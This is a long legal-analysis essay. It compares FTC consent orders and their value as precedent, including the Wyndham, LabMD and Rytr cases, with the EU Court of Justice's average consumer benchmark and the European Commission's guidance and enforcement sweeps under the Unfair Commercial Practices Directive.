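| Pay for outside checks | Google and Facebook had to have independent professionals assess their privacy programs every two years |
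| Report changes | The phone maker HTC had to notify the FTC of events such as a merger or bankruptcy |

Some of these terms cover more than the alleged violation, as the "fencing-in" terms in the window orders did. The FTC accused the advertising company Chitika of misleading people about how long their opt-outs from targeted advertising lasted, and the order required extensive notices about the company's use of data. Commissioners have disagreed about how far such terms may go. In a 2000 case, Orson Swindle argued that a false claim about the use of personal information did not justify imposing privacy requirements on the company. Two of his colleagues thought the requirements were reasonably related to the misconduct.

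Violating an order can lead to civil penalties, which in 2014 could reach $16,000 per violation. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then a record, to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser in violation of the order it had signed a year earlier. The penalty equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue, which was $37.9 billion. For a company of that size, two decades of outside assessments may matter more than the fine.

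### The argument for a common law of settlements

Chris Wolf, who led the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every consent order as soon as it came out. He read the complaint to see what conduct the FTC considered illegal, and the order to see what practices the agency might recommend to everyone.

The FTC encouraged the use of consent orders as precedent. Toby Levin, a senior attorney there until 2005, said the audience for an order was "every similarly situated company". If an industry seemed to ignore the message, the agency might bring another case or send warning letters. Joel Winston, another former official, said the FTC could pursue only a small fraction of violators and chose cases that would influence the rest. After he moved to private practice, he was surprised to find law firms analyzing "literally every word".

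Solove and Hartzog concluded that the settlements worked like common law, which judges build by deciding each case consistently with earlier ones. The FTC was not obliged to follow its earlier settlements, but they found hardly any recorded inconsistencies. Levin said that staff memos proposing a new case typically cited earlier complaints and orders. David Vladeck, a former head of the consumer protection bureau, said that companies under investigation cited them too. Solove and Hartzog thought the FTC's vague standards had, over time, become specific enough to resemble rules.

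Much of this evidence comes from emails by former FTC officials and a leading privacy lawyer. It shows convincingly that specialists treat settlements as precedent, but it is weaker evidence about small companies that have never hired a specialist.

### Settlements as accusations

Szoka compared the settlements to indictments, which set out charges that a prosecutor has not yet proved. The complaint states facts and legal conclusions without really connecting them, and the order adds no analysis. In antitrust law, by contrast, courts had spent decades forcing the FTC to explain and improve its theories, with help from economists.

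He also explained why companies settle even when the FTC's legal theory is doubtful and they might win. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so signing a consent order is relatively cheap compared with fighting the case. The hotel company Wyndham spent $5 million on legal costs before the FTC had sued it. A company may also have to argue its case twice inside the agency, first to an administrative law judge and then to the commissioners, before it reaches an independent court.

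Solove and Hartzog considered the danger that the FTC would set precedents by bullying small companies, but pointed out that it had pursued Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Those companies had the money either to fight or to comply, and a company that finds an order tolerable has little reason to spend years in court to correct the law for its competitors.

Another objection is that settlements never show what is lawful. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek made this argument in 2014 about the FTC's competition cases and called for formal guidelines instead. *Due Process and the FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection* (Semendyai, 2016) applied their criticisms to data security. A judge has to address both sides' arguments in a decision, while settlement documents present only the FTC's.

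Vladeck unintentionally strengthened this objection when he said that FTC staff would not bring a data security case if there was an argument that the company's practices were reasonable. This means that the settlements mostly describe clear failures. If ten companies settle because they required no passwords, the eleventh learns that it needs passwords, but not whether eight characters are enough. The ASA's ruling in favor of Shell gave other advertisers an example of acceptable conduct, which settlements cannot do.

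### A test in the statute

A litigated order lets the FTC seek penalties from companies outside the case, but a consent order does not. This difference is a fairly direct test of whether settlements are precedent.

Suppose two fitness app companies secretly sell their users' health data. If the FTC litigates against the first, wins a final order and sends the decision to the second, the second risks penalties if it continues. If the first company settles instead, the FTC can still send the second a copy of the settlement, but it would have to prove the second company's violation from the beginning and could not use the settlement to seek penalties.

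Settlements fail this test. Solove and Hartzog could answer that they never claimed otherwise, since they acknowledged that a consent order is legally more like a contract. They were describing how lawyers and FTC staff behave, which the statute does not contradict. But the statute does limit what the FTC can do when a company reads the settlements and ignores them.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham became one of the first companies to challenge the FTC's data security cases in court. Hackers had broken into its systems three times between 2008 and 2010, obtained the records of 619,000 customers and caused more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The company argued that it had no fair notice of the security measures Section 5 required.

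The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defense in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). Wyndham had insisted that courts should interpret the statute themselves, without deferring to the FTC. The judges replied that it was therefore entitled only to notice of what the statute itself meant, and the statute called for weighing likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. Wyndham had enough notice because it could foresee that a court might rule against it. The FTC alleged that the company had used no firewall at critical points, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep default passwords. The judges thought Wyndham should have recognized, at least after the second attack, that it could lose in court.

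The judges only partly supported the common-law argument. They agreed with Wyndham that earlier consent orders "were of little use" for determining what Section 5 required, because the orders admitted no liability and mostly governed one company's future conduct. They found the complaints more helpful, since every allegation in a 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched one against Wyndham. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that advised against many of Wyndham's alleged practices.

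Separating complaints from orders is sensible because a complaint describes what the FTC thinks a company did wrong, while the order may add precautions that the law does not require of anyone else. But Semendyai thought the judges should not have relied on complaints either, because complaints are untested accusations. He preferred to ask whether a company had followed its industry's accepted security practices, which experts could establish in court.

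The judges also had doubts about who reads these documents. At the hearing, they asked whether the FTC had ever told the public to consult complaints and consent orders for guidance, and the FTC's lawyer could not give an example. He said only that "a careful general counsel" pays attention to what the FTC does. Wyndham could not use this point because it had not claimed to be unaware of the documents.

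### Two clinical trials

In health advertising, a demanding term spread through settlements before a court examined it. The FTC had long required companies to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims, without fixing the number or type of studies. Around 2010 it began writing a more exact requirement into some orders. Nestlé, for example, agreed to have two human clinical studies before claiming that a children's drink reduced absences from school or shortened bouts of diarrhea.

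The juice company POM Wonderful refused to settle. In 2013, the FTC found that it had made misleading claims about pomegranate juice and diseases such as prostate cancer, and ordered it to have two randomized trials before making disease claims again. In January 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of deception and agreed that the FTC could require one trial. But it held that the FTC had not justified requiring two in every case, because the Constitution protects truthful advertising and a single good trial might give consumers useful information.

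In *United States v. Bayer*, decided later that year, the government sought a similar result under an older order, from 2007, in which Bayer had agreed to have competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about its supplements. The government accused Bayer of violating the order by advertising a probiotic without clinical trials of the kind used for drugs. The judge ruled for Bayer because the company had no notice from the order or the FTC's guidance that it needed such trials.

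*POM Wonderful* limited the requirement the FTC could impose on a company that contests its case, although a company that settles may still agree to a stricter one. *Bayer* prevented the government from reading a strict new requirement into the general wording of a consent order that a company had accepted years before.

### An order too vague to enforce

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, also refused to settle. Its billing manager's computer had LimeWire, a file-sharing program, which she had set to share her documents folder. That folder contained a 1,718-page file with personal information on 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file.

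An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency had not proved that the laboratory's poor security caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The commissioners reversed this decision and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The order was to last until at least 2036, although the laboratory had gone out of business.

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the appeals judge Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but held that the FTC's order was unenforceable because it did not tell the company to stop any specific practice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explained that the FTC would need clear and convincing evidence that LabMD had disobeyed to punish a violation, and that the court thought the FTC could never prove this under so vague a standard. Tjoflat suggested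 that the FTC could have written a narrow order requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorized programs.

LabMD's order came from litigation, but Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) pointed out that most of the FTC's data security settlements contained similar requirements, so their enforceability was now in doubt too. The decision also weakens Solove and Hartzog's claim that the settlements were turning standards into rules, because an order to be "reasonable" replaces one open standard with another. The sign-up instructions in the later Amazon settlement were much easier to check.

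Tjoflat also wrote that once the FTC establishes in a contested case that a practice is unfair, the practice becomes "in effect" an addendum to Section 5, much like a rule. Settlements usually replace such contested cases.

### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a service that could produce large numbers of reviews regardless of their accuracy. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr agreed to a consent order that bars it from offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials, and the FTC made the order final on December 16, 2024.

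Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, because someone might use them to create a false advertisement.

A year later Ferguson was the chairman, and Republicans held the only two filled seats of five, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). In July 2025 the White House had told the agency to review its orders and try to change any that placed an undue burden on AI innovation. On December 22 the two commissioners canceled the Rytr order. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* notes that this was unusual, especially without a petition from the company.

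The commissioners relied on the public interest alone, without new facts or a change in the law. The FTC must normally give the company 30 days to respond, but Rytr had consented.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

- it provides deceptive marketing material;
- it sells something inherently deceptive; or
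- it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

The commissioners thought the complaint fit none of them. It acknowledged that the tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft, and did not allege that anyone had published a false review.

This argument is more persuasive than the one about pencils. A pencil has many uses, while Rytr offered a specific "Testimonial & Review" feature, and in the original complaint the FTC called posting fake reviews the feature's "likely only use". But the FTC had not shown that customers used it for that. The cancellation also contains the kind of legal reasoning that Szoka found missing from settlements. No court reviewed either version of the FTC's position.

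### Commissioners whom the president can remove

The law had long allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. A new president could choose the chair immediately but often had to wait for a vacancy to change the majority.

In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. In his letters, he called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The Supreme Court ruled 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. It overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the restriction.

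The ruling left consent orders in place, but it makes it easier for a president to replace commissioners who want to keep a predecessor's policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls this "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". It also suggests that Congress could require a supermajority for agency decisions, so that members of the minority party would have to agree, although this would make it harder for the agency to act.

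The change matters more for settlements than for court decisions. New commissioners cannot vote to overturn *LabMD* or *POM Wonderful*, but settlements have no comparable protection. Solove and Hartzog themselves wrote that precedent depends largely on "custom and norms". Semendyai warned in 2016 that new commissioners could abandon the FTC's earlier positions at any time. They did so openly with Rytr before the Supreme Court had ruled.

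Being able to reverse an order quickly also has advantages. If the Rytr order was a mistake, canceling it after a year was better than enforcing it for decades. But other companies could rely on the order much less than its 20-year term suggested. In December 2024, a cautious lawyer would have read it as a reason not to build a review generator. The two dissents had no legal force, but they were a better guide to the FTC's position a year later.

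## 1998 to 2026: How the Court of Justice built the average consumer benchmark

The average consumer, the central concept of European deception law, came from judges rather than an agency. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) developed it while answering questions about products such as cosmetics, ice cream bars and eggs. National courts must follow the CJEU's reading of EU law until the CJEU or the EU legislature changes it, whereas two FTC commissioners were able to cancel the Rytr order a year after it became final.

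### Questions from national courts

National authorities and courts apply EU consumer law to individual traders. If a case depends on what an EU text means, the national court can suspend it and send questions to the CJEU, a procedure called a preliminary reference. The CJEU interprets the law, and the national court then decides the case according to that interpretation, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue (CJEU, 2024).

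### Clinique and Mars

The early cases were about trade as well as deception. When a country bans a label as misleading, it also keeps out goods that may be lawful elsewhere in the EU. Its courts can exclude more imports if they assume consumers are gullible. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the CJEU's approach back to *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), in which the court favoured informing consumers over prohibiting commercial practices.

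Several of the cases came from Germany, where courts were especially protective of consumers. *Consumer information in the case law of the European Court of Justice*, written from a German point of view, contrasted the German courts' view of consumers as helpless and misled by advertising with the CJEU's view of them as sensible and attentive.

In *Clinique* (1994), a German association tried to stop Estée Lauder from selling cosmetics under the name "Clinique", because buyers might think of a clinic and expect medical effects. The company had previously sold them in Germany as "Linique". The CJEU ruled that EU law did not allow the ban. Shops sold the products as cosmetics, not as medicines, and the name had apparently misled nobody in other countries.

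*Mars* (1995) concerned ice cream bars with "+10%" printed on a colored band that covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. Another German association argued that buyers would expect the extra ice cream to match the size of the band. The CJEU replied that reasonably circumspect consumers know that the size of a promotional marking need not match the size of the increase.

### The six-grain eggs

The full formula comes from the CJEU's *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky v Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998). Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs labeled "six-grain — 10 fresh eggs". The six cereals made up only 60 percent of the hens' feed, and the company put a slip in each pack praising the feed's effect on the eggs. In 1989 the local food office told the company to remove the description and the slip. A German appeal court agreed that the description and slip were likely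 to mislead many consumers into thinking that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special qualities. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence of this.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether judges should find out what real consumers expect, with a survey if necessary, or use a legal concept of the consumer. It also asked whether, if real expectations mattered, judges should look at informed or casual shoppers, and whether a certain percentage of consumers could be enough to decide the question.

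The CJEU answered that a judge must ask what the claim would lead an average consumer to expect. It described this consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Like the FTC in 1983, it presented its test as a summary of earlier cases, including *Clinique* and *Mars*. It had decided those cases without an expert report or a poll, and it thought national judges should generally be able to do the same.

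A judge who has "particular difficulty" deciding whether a claim misleads may still order a survey or an expert report under national law and use the result as guidance. The CJEU left each national court to determine, under its own law, what percentage of consumers would have to be misled to justify a ban. It also did not say whether the eggs' description was misleading, so nine years after the food office's notice, the German court still had to apply the test and decide the case.

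In an earlier case about imported cars whose price was low because they had fewer accessories, the CJEU held that advertising the price could be misleading only if a significant number of buyers did not know why it was low. In *Sektkellerei Kessler*, a later case about a protected wine term, the CJEU held that a mere risk of confusion was not enough for a ban. The brand name had to be actually likely to mislead consumers and affect what they bought. A judge who relies on personal judgment therefore still has to make a finding about the people who buy the product.

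In *Estée Lauder v Lancaster* (2000), the CJEU acknowledged that consumers may differ from one country to another. Estée Lauder objected to the word "lifting" in the name of a rival's firming cream, arguing that buyers might expect a lasting effect like that of a surgical facelift. The CJEU doubted that the average consumer would expect this, but it told the German court to check whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave the word a different meaning in Germany. According to a summary by the legal database Lexploria, a country may ban such a name if it misleads the average consumer about the product's characteristics.

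### The formula in the directive

The EU legislature put the CJEU's formula into recital 18 of the UCPD in 2005 and added the "social, cultural and linguistic factors" from the face cream case. Article 5 applies the test to the average consumer whom the practice reaches or to whom it is addressed. If the trader targets a particular group, such as students, the judge considers the average member of that group.

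Article 5 has a separate test for vulnerable consumers, which can apply even if the trader was not targeting them. The practice must be likely to distort the behavior only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. The trader must also have been in a position where it could reasonably foresee this. The judge then asks how the average member of that group would react.

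Suppose a mobile game for all ages shows a crying cartoon animal above a "Help him" button that spends real money. Most adults would recognize that tapping the button is a purchase, but many six-year-olds would not. Young children are an identifiable group, and a company that puts cartoon animals in its game can expect young children to play it. A judge could therefore assess the button from the viewpoint of an average young child.

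The directive protects credulous people much less when they do not form such a group. *European “consumer” notion* (Luzak, 2025) quotes the CJEU's 2024 statement that a practice is not prohibited if it could mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". American law had moved in the same direction, from Clark's concern for "the credulous" to the FTC's reasonable consumer.

### A correct list on a misleading package

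A court that expects a lot of consumers can excuse a misleading package if the truth is printed somewhere on it. In a 2000 case about Darbo strawberry jam, the CJEU held that the presence of pectin, a gelling agent, did not by itself make the claim "naturally pure" misleading, because the ingredient list included it.

The CJEU's *Teekanne* (2015) limited this reasoning. A German company sold a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure". The package had pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers and a seal that read "only natural ingredients" (CMS Law-Now, 2015). The ingredient list was correct, but the tea contained no flavoring obtained from raspberries or vanilla. It contained hibiscus, apple, blackberry leaves and natural flavorings that tasted like raspberry and vanilla.

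The CJEU ruled that a package may not suggest through its appearance, wording or pictures that an ingredient is present if only the ingredient list reveals that it is absent. The court explained in its press release on the case, *The labelling of a foodstuff must not mislead the consumer* (2015), that even an accurate and complete list may fail to correct a false impression.

*The Behaviour of the Average Consumer* (2016) called this "a significant realignment", because the CJEU had earlier considered consumers adequately protected if they could find the information. The two food cases are still compatible. A shopper who wonders what the vague phrase "naturally pure" means has a reason to read the ingredients list, but one who sees raspberries on a box of raspberry tea does not.

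*Teekanne* concerned a directive on food labels, and *Gut Springenheide* concerned a regulation on eggs. The CJEU has used the average consumer benchmark in many areas of law, so a judge applying the UCPD may have to rely on rulings about other legislation.

### Real consumers and the Compass Banca ruling

Many researchers doubt that ordinary shoppers are as attentive as the formula suggests. Behavioral economists have identified predictable errors that even competent people make, and legal scholars began applying this work to the directive soon after 2005. Hinrichs and De Hert report that the criticism has grown as companies use personal data to find and exploit individual customers' weaknesses. Some scholars want judges to treat vulnerability as something everyone experiences rather than an exception for certain groups.

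An Italian court put the criticism to the CJEU in a case about personal loans. From 2015 to 2018, the bank Compass Banca offered borrowers optional insurance with their loans, and some of the risks it covered were unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority believed that presenting the two together led customers to think they had to take both. This is an example of framing, in which the way a choice is presented affects the decision.

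The authority wanted customers to have seven days between signing the two contracts. The bank offered instead to contact them a week after they bought the insurance, ask whether they wanted to keep it, and pay the premium for that week. The authority rejected this offer and in 2019 fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked whether the average consumer benchmark should reflect "bounded rationality", the theory that people decide with limited attention, memory and information.

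In *Compass Banca SpA v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the average consumer formula but explained its terms. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what everyone can be presumed to know, but not the details of the particular transaction, which the trader has to provide. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still be subject to cognitive biases.

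However, a possible bias is not enough for a violation. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, it must be "duly established" that the practice would materially distort a reasonable person's behavior in the particular circumstances. The CJEU also held that offering the loan and the insurance together was not automatically unfair, because the practice is not on the directive's list of banned practices. Framing alone did not amount to pressure, so it could not make the offer aggressive. The offer might still have misled borrowers about whether they needed the insurance. The bank maintained that it had informed them properly, and the CJEU left that question to the Italian court.

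The ruling also bars authorities from imposing a waiting period on all lenders as a precaution. An authority can order one for a particular trader whose practice it has found unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

This answer only partly satisfies the critics. It prevents a trader from arguing that reasonable people have no biases, but that argument would have been hard to defend anyway. Hinrichs and De Hert recount that Advocate General Emiliou, the CJEU's legal adviser, had pointed out that consumers who always acted rationally would not need protection from having their behavior distorted. The authority now has to prove the effect of a bias, however, and Hinrichs and De Hert consider that threshold rather high and expect national courts to apply it in different ways.

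*Who is the average consumer?* partly defends the benchmark. Judges are deciding how much protection consumers should have, and studies of how people behave cannot settle that on their own. A survey might show that half of all shoppers ignore small print, but not whether the law should require them to read it. This is a good reason not to reduce the test to a percentage. Judges still need evidence, though, because the directive also requires them to determine the consumer's "typical reaction", which is partly a factual question.

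### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The CJEU has continued to use the benchmark without changing the formula. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) describes a December 2025 judgment about trademarks consisting of the surname of a fashion designer who no longer worked for the company that owned them. The CJEU held that the designer's departure alone did not make the marks misleading. A court may revoke them if their use actually deceives the average consumer into believing that the designer is still involved, or creates a sufficiently serious risk of that.

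A month earlier, the CJEU had decided a case about "non-alcoholic gin" under a regulation that reserves the word "gin" for drinks with at least 37.5 percent alcohol. Adding "non-alcoholic" did not make the name lawful. The product might well have passed the average consumer test, since few buyers would expect alcohol in it, but the regulation did not require the judge to consider what consumers would think.

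### A packet of pasta

The CJEU's *Lidl Italia Srl v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2026) concerns a package that is harder to judge than the raspberry tea's. The supermarket chain Lidl sold pasta in packets that highlighted its Italian origin and stated that the wheat was milled in Italy, but a significant part of the wheat was grown elsewhere. In 2019 the Italian authority fined Lidl €1 million because shoppers were likely to assume that the wheat was Italian too. It wanted the foreign origin displayed next to the Italian claims and just as prominently, or at least on the same side of the packet.

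Lidl argued that only the EU's food information rules applied, under which the maximum fine in Italy was €24,000. The CJEU ruled in April 2026 that the authority could also apply the UCPD. It added that a food label that meets the food regulation's fair information requirements cannot, in principle, violate the directive. This safe harbor gives companies little certainty, because one of those requirements is that the label must not be misleading.

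The CJEU did not decide whether the packet misled anyone. The table shows how much the case law would help an Italian judge decide that question if the wheat's origin appeared in small print on the back.

| Question | What the benchmark settles | What the judge still decides |
|---|---|---|
| What does the front suggest? | True statements can mislead through the overall presentation | Whether shoppers think of Italian wheat or only of Italian milling |
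| Does the back correct it? | Accurate small print does not necessarily cure a false impression | Whether the front gives shoppers a reason to turn the packet over |
| What do shoppers already know? | Only general knowledge counts, and it can differ by country | Whether Italians generally know that pasta makers import wheat |
| Does it affect the purchase? | The impression must be likely to change a decision | Whether the average shopper would have chosen another pasta |
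| How many people must be misled? | EU law sets no percentage | Whether to order a survey, and what result would be enough |

The authority's view seems reasonable. A shopper who cares about Italian pasta may well care where the wheat grew, and the statement about milling could strengthen the impression that all the wheat was Italian. But the statement was true, while the tea package had pictured ingredients that the tea did not contain. If a survey found that 30 percent of shoppers expected only Italian wheat, one judge could consider that enough for a ban and another could find that the average consumer was not misled, without either misreading the CJEU.

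## 2005 to 2026: EU Commission guidance and national enforcement sweeps

An Italian court has to judge Lidl's pasta packet because the UCPD's test for misleading practices depends on how the average consumer would react. The EU legislature settled the matter in advance for some other practices by listing them as always unfair. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, publishes guidance on the rest of the directive and on unclear entries in the list. National authorities enforce the law, sometimes by checking many traders at once.

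### From the list to the general clause

The list is the easiest part of the directive to enforce, because an authority does not have to prove any effect on consumers. The European Union listed 31 practices in 2005, 23 misleading and eight aggressive, to provide "greater legal certainty". They include falsely stating that an offer will end very soon, calling a product free when the customer has to pay more than unavoidable costs such as delivery, and telling customers that the seller's job is in danger if they don't buy.

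If no entry fits, the authority can apply the tests for misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence by the trader limits the average consumer's freedom of choice enough to change a decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, with or without threats. Authorities also consider whether the trader has put "onerous or disproportionate" obstacles in the way of customers who want to end a contract. The general clause prohibits any other unfair practices.

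Suppose an online shop displays a countdown clock for a sale. If the clock restarts whenever it reaches zero, the shop is probably breaking the list's ban on false time limits. If the sale ends on time but the shop invented the "original" price, that ban doesn't apply, and the authority has to show that the false discount is likely to change the average consumer's decision. If the price and the deadline are both genuine but the clock flashes and covers half the page, the authority may be able to rely only on the general clause. It would have to show that the shop fell short of professional diligence and that the clock was likely to distort what people bought.

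### How the list has grown

The EU legislature has extended the list twice. The first additions have applied since May 2022 and concern consumer reviews, paid placement in search results and the resale of event tickets, according to a summary by the Council of the European Union.

The second set came with Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 27, 2026, and deals with environmental claims and products that wear out early. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains two of the new entries on environmental claims.

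Entry 4a bans generic claims, such as "green", unless the trader can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim. The trader can do this by meeting the standards of the EU's official ecolabel or an officially recognized national or regional ecolabel of the same kind, or by reaching the top performance level in another EU law. A claim isn't generic if the trader specifies it clearly and prominently on the same medium. A detergent maker can therefore print "Green: bottle made from recycled plastic" on the label if this is true and not otherwise misleading, but it cannot print only "green" on the bottle and put the explanation on its website.

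Entry 4c bans claims that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate if the trader bases them on offsetting, which usually means paying for emission cuts elsewhere. Unlike the FTC's Green Guides, both entries are binding.

The legislature did not put all the new provisions on the list. Claims about future environmental performance, for example, still require a case-by-case assessment of their effect on consumers.

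Even the listed bans leave room for judgment. In its answers, the Commission explains that "green" or "blue" in a brand name is an environmental claim only if the average consumer is likely to associate it with an environmental benefit. A piano maker called Green & Sons is probably safe, but a detergent called Green Wave probably is not. An authority applying entry 4a may therefore first have to assess how the average consumer would understand the name, even though the list was supposed to make that assessment unnecessary.

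### Guidance that binds nobody

EU member states had to apply the directive from December 2007. In 2009, European Commission staff published the first guidance on it, *Guidance on the implementation/application of Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices*. According to its first page, the guidance does not bind even the Commission. Staff had discussed the directive with national authorities and others, partly in an informal working group, and wrote about the problems they raised. The Commission called the guidance "a living document" that would change as national enforcers sent in more information.

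Commission staff replaced the earlier guidance in 2016 with the *Guidance on the implementation/application of Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices*. By then the CJEU had decided enough cases on the directive for the staff to list them by year in an annex. They also used examples from case law to explain the main concepts, and added sections on subjects such as personalized pricing and car rental.

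The third version, from December 2021, is a notice adopted by the Commission itself instead of a staff document. The Commission says it covers influencers, customer reviews, games and dark patterns, among other subjects.

This change in status did not make the guidance binding, and a national court that doubts a passage can ignore it or refer the question to the CJEU. The FTC can bring its own cases after issuing a guide, but the Commission has had to rely on national authorities to enforce the UCPD.

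The guidance also tends to come late. The Commission said in 2026 that it normally updates the guidance only after court rulings, enforcement decisions and practical experience have accumulated. The 2021 version therefore does not cover the new environmental entries, and traders must rely on the *Questions & Answers*, which the Commission describes as its staff's preliminary views. Waiting makes the guidance better informed, but a company that had to redesign its packaging by September 2026 needed answers before any court had considered the new entries.

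### Dark patterns in the 2021 guidance

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users against their own interests. The 2021 guidance describes them as a type of "malicious nudging", according to Taylor Wessing's *What is a dark pattern* (2022). Traders can use personal data to tailor them to individual users or show everyone the same design. Some dark patterns exploit people's tendency to leave a preselected option unchanged, or their fear that a product will sell out. The Commission wrote that traders should take appropriate measures to keep their interfaces from distorting consumers' decisions.

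Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* quotes the Commission's explanation that the directive applies to any unfair commercial practice "regardless of their classification", so the Commission was not announcing a new prohibition. To win a case, an authority must show that a design falls under the list, one of the two tests or the general clause, and not merely call it a dark pattern.

Since the CJEU's 2024 *Compass Banca* ruling, an authority that bases its case on a cognitive bias must also prove the bias's effect. A company that reads only the Commission's 2021 guidance could therefore overestimate how easily an authority can win.

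### From paid bloggers to a proposed rule

The 2009 guidance includes cases that several national authorities had reported to the Commission. Cosmetics companies had paid bloggers to promote their products on a blog aimed at teenagers, without other users knowing. Pinsent Masons quotes the guidance as saying that the authorities considered this a hidden commercial practice.

The directive already banned unidentified paid editorial content and traders posing as consumers, but the legislature had written those bans with older media in mind. The national cases showed how they could apply to a blog. The passage does not name the companies or give the authorities' reasoning, so a blogger who received a free lipstick but no money could not tell from it whether she had to disclose the gift.

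The Commission's 2021 guidance treats any form of consideration as commercial, including discounts, trips and gifts the influencer did not ask for (Wiggin, 2022). Under the guidance, the brand may also be liable, especially if it had editorial control. In November 2026 the Commission proposed turning the principle into a binding rule with prescribed wording.

| Text | Legal force | What it adds for paid endorsements |
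|---|---|---|
| Directive, 2005 | Binding through national law | Bans unidentified paid editorial content and posing as a consumer |
| Guidance, 2009 | None | Treats secret payments to bloggers as a hidden commercial practice |
| Guidance, 2021 | None | Counts any benefit, even an unsolicited gift, and warns brands that they may be liable |
| Proposed regulation, 2026 | None until adopted | Requires "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" in every communication, and makes brands ensure that influencers comply |

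The proposal came 17 years after the first passage. Over that time, the question for an influencer changed from whether followers would realize a post was paid for to whether the post contains one of two phrases.

### National differences

The directive is meant to set the same rules across the EU, and in most areas countries may not adopt stricter ones. But each country could choose where to put the rules in its own law and whether courts or an administrative authority would enforce them. According to the European Commission, Germany, Austria, Denmark and Spain added them to laws on unfair competition, France and Italy to their consumer codes, and the Netherlands to its civil code. Most countries finished adding the rules to national law only in 2008 or later, and the CJEU ruled against two for doing so late.

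These choices affect who brings a case. Private associations started the German lawsuits over Clinique cosmetics and Mars bars in the 1990s. In Italy the competition authority, the AGCM, investigates and fines traders itself, as it did with Compass Banca and Lidl. AGCM's *Unfair practices and unlawful advertising* also describes a kind of misleading practice in which a trader leads consumers to disregard normal safety rules, for instance by playing down a risk. The directive's main test does not mention this practice, but the directive leaves health and safety rules to other laws, so countries have room for additions like this.

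A trader selling across Europe can therefore face 27 national versions of the same text, with different enforcers and interpretations.

### How a sweep works

In a sweep, authorities in several countries look for the same kind of breach at the same time. They do this under a 2017 EU regulation on consumer protection cooperation, and the Commission usually coordinates the work. Sweeps have covered environmental claims, manipulative designs in online shops, and influencers.

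If the authorities choose to examine countdown clocks, they first agree on a checklist so that officials in Portugal and Finland look for the same thing. An official opens a shop's website, records the clock and the price, and returns after the clock runs out. If the shop still offers the same price, the official notes a suspected breach of the ban on false time limits.

This is only a suspicion, because the shop may have an explanation. The national authority must then investigate, hear the shop's side and decide whether to ask for a change, order one or impose a fine. If the shop operates in many countries, their authorities can act together. In these coordinated cases, according to EU Monitor, countries must allow fines of at least 4 percent of the shop's turnover, or at least €2 million if they cannot determine the turnover.

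The result of a sweep depends on how the authorities count and which shops they check. If they check 500 shops, find countdown clocks on 60 and suspect that 25 are false, they can report a problem in 5 percent of all shops checked or in 42 percent of those that use clocks. Neither figure applies to the whole market if officials picked shops that customers had complained about. A lower figure the following year might mean that shops had improved, or only that officials had checked different ones.

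Some practices are also much easier to check than others. Anyone who waits can see a countdown clock restart. To judge whether the claim "made with less water" is misleading, an official needs the manufacturer's evidence and an opinion on how shoppers understand the claim. An influencer may look compliant because nobody can see that a company paid for the post. And if a shop personalizes its pages, the official sees the offer shown to new visitors, which may differ from the one shown to regular customers.

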